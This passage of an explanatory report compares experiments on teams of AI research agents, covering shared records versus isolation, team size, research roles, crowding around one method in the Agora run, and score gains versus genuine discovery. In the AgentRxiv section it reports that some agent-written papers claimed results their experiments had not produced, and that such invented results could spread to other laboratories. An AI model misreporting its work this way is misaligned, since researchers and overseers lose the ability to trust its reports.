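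Running isolated agents with different base models from the same starting program would help show whether shared weights explain the coincidence. If every model's agents halved the batch size first, shared weights would not be needed to explain it, though similar training data could still play a part. If copies of each model started with the same idea but different models started with different ideas, the weights would be the better explanation. The researchers did run the full system with OpenAI's Codex, which reached 0.9765, but they compared its final score with Claude's and not the agents' first ideas.

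### How much of the difference comes from sharing?

Each condition had one run, and scores vary by chance from run to run. When the researchers repeated the same configurations, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.0007. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0007, or about 0.0010. Removing discussion worsened the score by 0.0037, more than three standard deviations. Also hiding the records worsened it by another 0.0019, a little under two standard deviations.

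The isolated group also had no analysts, so a fairer comparison is with a team that had no analysts but still shared findings. That team scored 0.9817, and the isolated agents did only 0.0016 worse. Three runs of the full system scored 0.9777, 0.9780 and 0.9795, so runs of the same setup can differ by that much.

The full system also ran longer, with 71 experiments to the isolated group's 50, but it had reached its final score by about the 45th. The isolated agents had to divide their 50 experiments, leaving about eight each, which probably mattered more. A single agent that ran all 50 reached 0.9790, better than the isolated group or the team with shared records and close to the full system's three-run average of 0.9784. The single agent could build each experiment on everything it had already tried.

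The single agent did worse at a later stage, when it started from the team's 0.9777 program and ran 100 experiments without an improvement. The full team accepted seven changes in 93 experiments and reached 0.9730, although one of the seven only recalibrated the starting score. The single agent never tried the team's first success, which was reordering two steps in the attention calculation. Both had the same weights, so the way the team's agents worked together may have led them to an idea that one agent alone was unlikely to have.

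The researchers repeated the comparison on three biomedical tasks, where higher scores are better. The agents had to build models that predict whether a molecule blocks a channel in heart cells, which cells respond to a signal, and how strongly a molecule binds to proteins in blood.

| Condition | Language-model training (lower is better) | Heart channel | Cell signals | Blood proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
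| Full system | 0.9777 | 0.867 | 0.924 | 0.873 |
| Shared records, no discussion | 0.9814 | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.714 |
| Sharing, no analysts | 0.9817 | 0.738 | 0.858 | 0.813 |
| Sharing, teams fixed in advance | 0.9833 | 0.807 | 0.628 | 0.811 |
| Full isolation | 0.9833 | 0.853 | 0.435 | 0.784 |

The isolated agents did very badly on the cell-signal task, but on the other two biomedical tasks they did better than agents that shared records but had no discussion. On the heart-channel task, they matched the average of three full runs, 0.853. The heart-channel test has only 132 molecules and the blood-protein test has 34, so a few predictions could change the ranking.

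Access to findings alone also didn't improve results on the language-model task. Teams fixed in advance could read and discuss everything, yet they did no better than isolated agents.

### Do larger teams do better?

The Harvard researchers also tried teams of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents, with both analysts and experimenters on each team. The third task was to predict how mutations affect the binding of the coronavirus spike protein.

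| Task | 2 agents | 4 agents | 9 agents | 14 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model training (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9778 | 0.9777 | 0.9821 |
| Heart channel (higher is better) | 0.780 | 0.803 | 0.867 | 0.843 |
| Spike protein (higher is better) | 0.874 | 0.835 | 0.670 | 0.506 |

The largest team was never the best, and the best size depended on the task. Most of these results come from single runs, but luck is unlikely to explain the spike protein result. Three runs with nine agents averaged 0.663 (standard deviation 0.025), far below the two-agent team's 0.874.

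Communication problems and the number of rounds may both explain part of this. In the language-model runs, the two-agent team ran 51 experiments in about 26 rounds, while the team of 14 ran 50 in about four. Agents that start experiments in the same round can't use each other's results, so the larger team had far fewer chances to build on earlier findings. The runs also varied in length, from 38 to 71 experiments.

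The researchers project that nine agents working fully in parallel would still reach a similar score in about a third of the time two agents would take. In a separate test with nine agents, four chips completed experiments only 2.18 times as fast as one, because the agents' own reasoning took up much of the time.

### Sharing with and without different roles

In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of organizing four agents. The agents either worked independently, shared findings, or shared findings and had different research roles, each with its own background knowledge and procedures. They rewrote *kernels*, small programs that do calculations on a graphics chip, to make them run faster. Every agent worked on the whole problem.

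The system shares information selectively. A leading agent passes on a finding with the conditions it was tested under, which would help when a setting works in one program and fails in another. It sends an unsolved problem to at most one extra agent, so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same doubtful explanation.

The table gives the running time of the best kernel in milliseconds, with two OpenAI models as the agents' base.

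| Model and kernel | Independent | Sharing | Sharing with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, kernel A | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, kernel B | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, kernel C | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6 Astra, kernel D | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, kernel A | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, kernel B | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, kernel D | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

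(With Luna, no team produced a correct version of kernel C.)

Sharing alone beat independent work in five of seven cases and made the result worse in the other two, by 31% and 13%. This is weak evidence that sharing alone helps, because it would win at least five of the seven cases 23% of the time even if it made no difference. Sharing with roles was best in all seven cases, which would happen about once in 2,187 attempts if the three arrangements were equally good.

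Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the third column, but other factors might. Zhou and colleagues did not give the three arrangements equal computing, and they did not measure whether the roles made the agents' ideas more varied. They also had no group with roles but without sharing, so the roles may explain most of the result. That would fit Anthropic's April 2026 study, in which both teams had a forum and the one with different starting directions did far better.

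### A laboratory's own papers and other laboratories' papers

An instance can also benefit from what earlier instances in the same project wrote down. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested this with a shared server for research papers written by AI agents. Each "laboratory" was a group of agents running on o3-mini. It read papers, ran experiments, wrote up the results and then began a new project. The laboratories looked for prompting methods that would help GPT-4o mini solve a set of 500 mathematics problems. Both are older OpenAI models. Without these methods, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems.

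One laboratory wrote 40 papers and consulted five papers from the server for each new project. Its best method reached 78.2%. Without access to its earlier papers, it stalled at 73.4–73.8% after about ten papers.

Schmidgall and Moor then let three laboratories share a server. The best method reached 79.8%, and the three laboratories averaged 78.7%. Three further runs of a single laboratory averaged 77.4%. A laboratory therefore gained more than 4 percentage points from its own earlier papers and a little over 1 point, or about six of the 500 problems, from other laboratories' papers.

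The best result also came from 120 papers instead of 40, at a cost of $280 instead of $92. Choosing from three times as many methods would probably give a somewhat higher maximum even without sharing. The laboratories sometimes repeated each other's ideas, because a paper appears on the server only after the work is done.

Some papers reported results that the experiments had not produced. Schmidgall and Moor checked by hand the accuracies they published, but other laboratories could read a paper as soon as it appeared, so invented results could spread as quickly as real ones.

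### Thirteen workers crowd around one method

A much longer run shows how agents use a shared record when nobody assigns the work. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI spent nearly 12 days on one problem. They had to set the weights of a new language model by drawing on 141 existing models, without training it on any text. None of the existing models had the same dimensions as the new one, so the agents couldn't simply copy one. Random weights scored 3.39 bits per byte, where lower is better, and a conventionally trained model of similar size scores about 1.0.

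The workers published every experiment, failure, hypothesis and check in Git, software that stores each version of a set of files and records which earlier version it came from. The first worker tried copying pieces of existing weights, scored 4.68, and published the failure with an explanation. Half an hour later, it reached 2.52 by using another model's predictions of how common each token is. Within six hours, three workers had extended this idea to pairs of tokens and reached 1.93.

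By the end, the workers had made 1,703 contributions and reached 1.899. The best method drew on a chain of 145 contributions from 15 accounts, and most links connected different accounts. The isolated agents at Harvard couldn't combine their work this way.

But the first 18 of the 1,124 scored contributions, all from the first day, produced about 98% of the improvement. The workers quickly took up each new best result, and most later work followed one line, while other branches soon died out.

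On the seventh day, the researchers found that more than a third of all activity belonged to one group of similar ideas, though with a stricter similarity threshold, the largest group had about 8%. They added displays of neglected directions and told eight workers to prefer those when one group dominated. Within two hours of the restart, one worker had its first success with a part of the model that nobody had used productively before. An hour later, another worker added this part to the leading method and set a new record by a small margin. The researchers introduced the displays and instructions together, so we can't tell which helped.

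The crowding can't come only from common weights, because the workers used several base models. A visible leader attracts any worker whose task is to improve the score. Eight workers also ran on the same machine and could see which scripts the others were running, which several used to choose their next experiment. This gave them some information about unfinished work, which the two CORAL agents lacked when they both built the same features.

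Zhang and colleagues' run shows that agents can build a long chain of work from a shared record, but that the record alone doesn't make them explore widely. The run had no isolated group for comparison, so it can't show whether 13 agents working separately would have done worse.

### Where the experiments agree and conflict

Agents did better when they could build on a long series of earlier results. That helps explain why a single agent with 50 experiments beat six isolated agents with about eight each, and why a laboratory with its own papers beat one without them. Copies of a model may benefit more from starting with the best result so far than from avoiding repeated work.

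Results conflict on whether shared records help agents that don't discuss the work or divide it up. Shared records helped greatly with cell signals and most of the kernels, but on two biomedical tasks and two kernels, agents with shared records did worse than isolated ones. Agents may adopt a finding where it doesn't hold, or stop looking for something better, but single runs can't confirm either explanation.

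The results on fixed roles also seem to conflict. Fixed roles gave the best results in the kernel experiments, but teams fixed in advance did badly in the Harvard system. This may be because the roles confined the agents more tightly at Harvard. In the kernel experiments, each agent kept working on the whole problem, so its role mainly affected where it looked. In the Harvard system, each team had one direction, such as the model's architecture. When a direction stopped producing improvements, the analysts called for a reorganization, which the fixed-team condition didn't allow.

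Two further Harvard runs support this explanation. Teams that the agents chose themselves but could not change later scored 0.9806, compared with 0.9833 for teams chosen in advance. When the researchers copied the successful run's initial teams and kept them fixed, the score was 0.9794, still worse than that run's 0.9777. The last difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the order of the scores is consistent with agents benefiting from different starting points and from freedom to leave them.

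### A better score is different from disruptive research

In all these experiments, researchers chose the goal and a program scored the results. The disruption score depends on later citations, so researchers can't use it to rate a kernel or a training setting that nobody has built on yet. The more basic problem is that agents can raise a fixed score by refining known methods. Schmidgall and Moor inspected the better methods from their laboratories and judged them to be mostly variations on existing algorithms.

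A later study, published by Anthropic in August 2026, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery, and improved the scores on all ten. They mostly settled on methods that researchers already favoured and improved them through many trials. The scores for flattery improved even though 98% of the agents' proposals for reducing it used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers.

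Workers can also keep refining a method after gains in the score have stopped meaning much. The last record in the Agora run improved on the previous one by 0.0000003 bits per byte, while the same program's score can differ by about 0.001 between two types of chip. All the workers also chose their changes using the same 200 test texts. A worker that proved these texts were a poor guide to the model's quality would have made a more important discovery than the last record, but would not have moved up the leaderboard. Similarly, a competition to reduce stomach acid would not have rewarded the researchers who found that bacteria cause ulcers.
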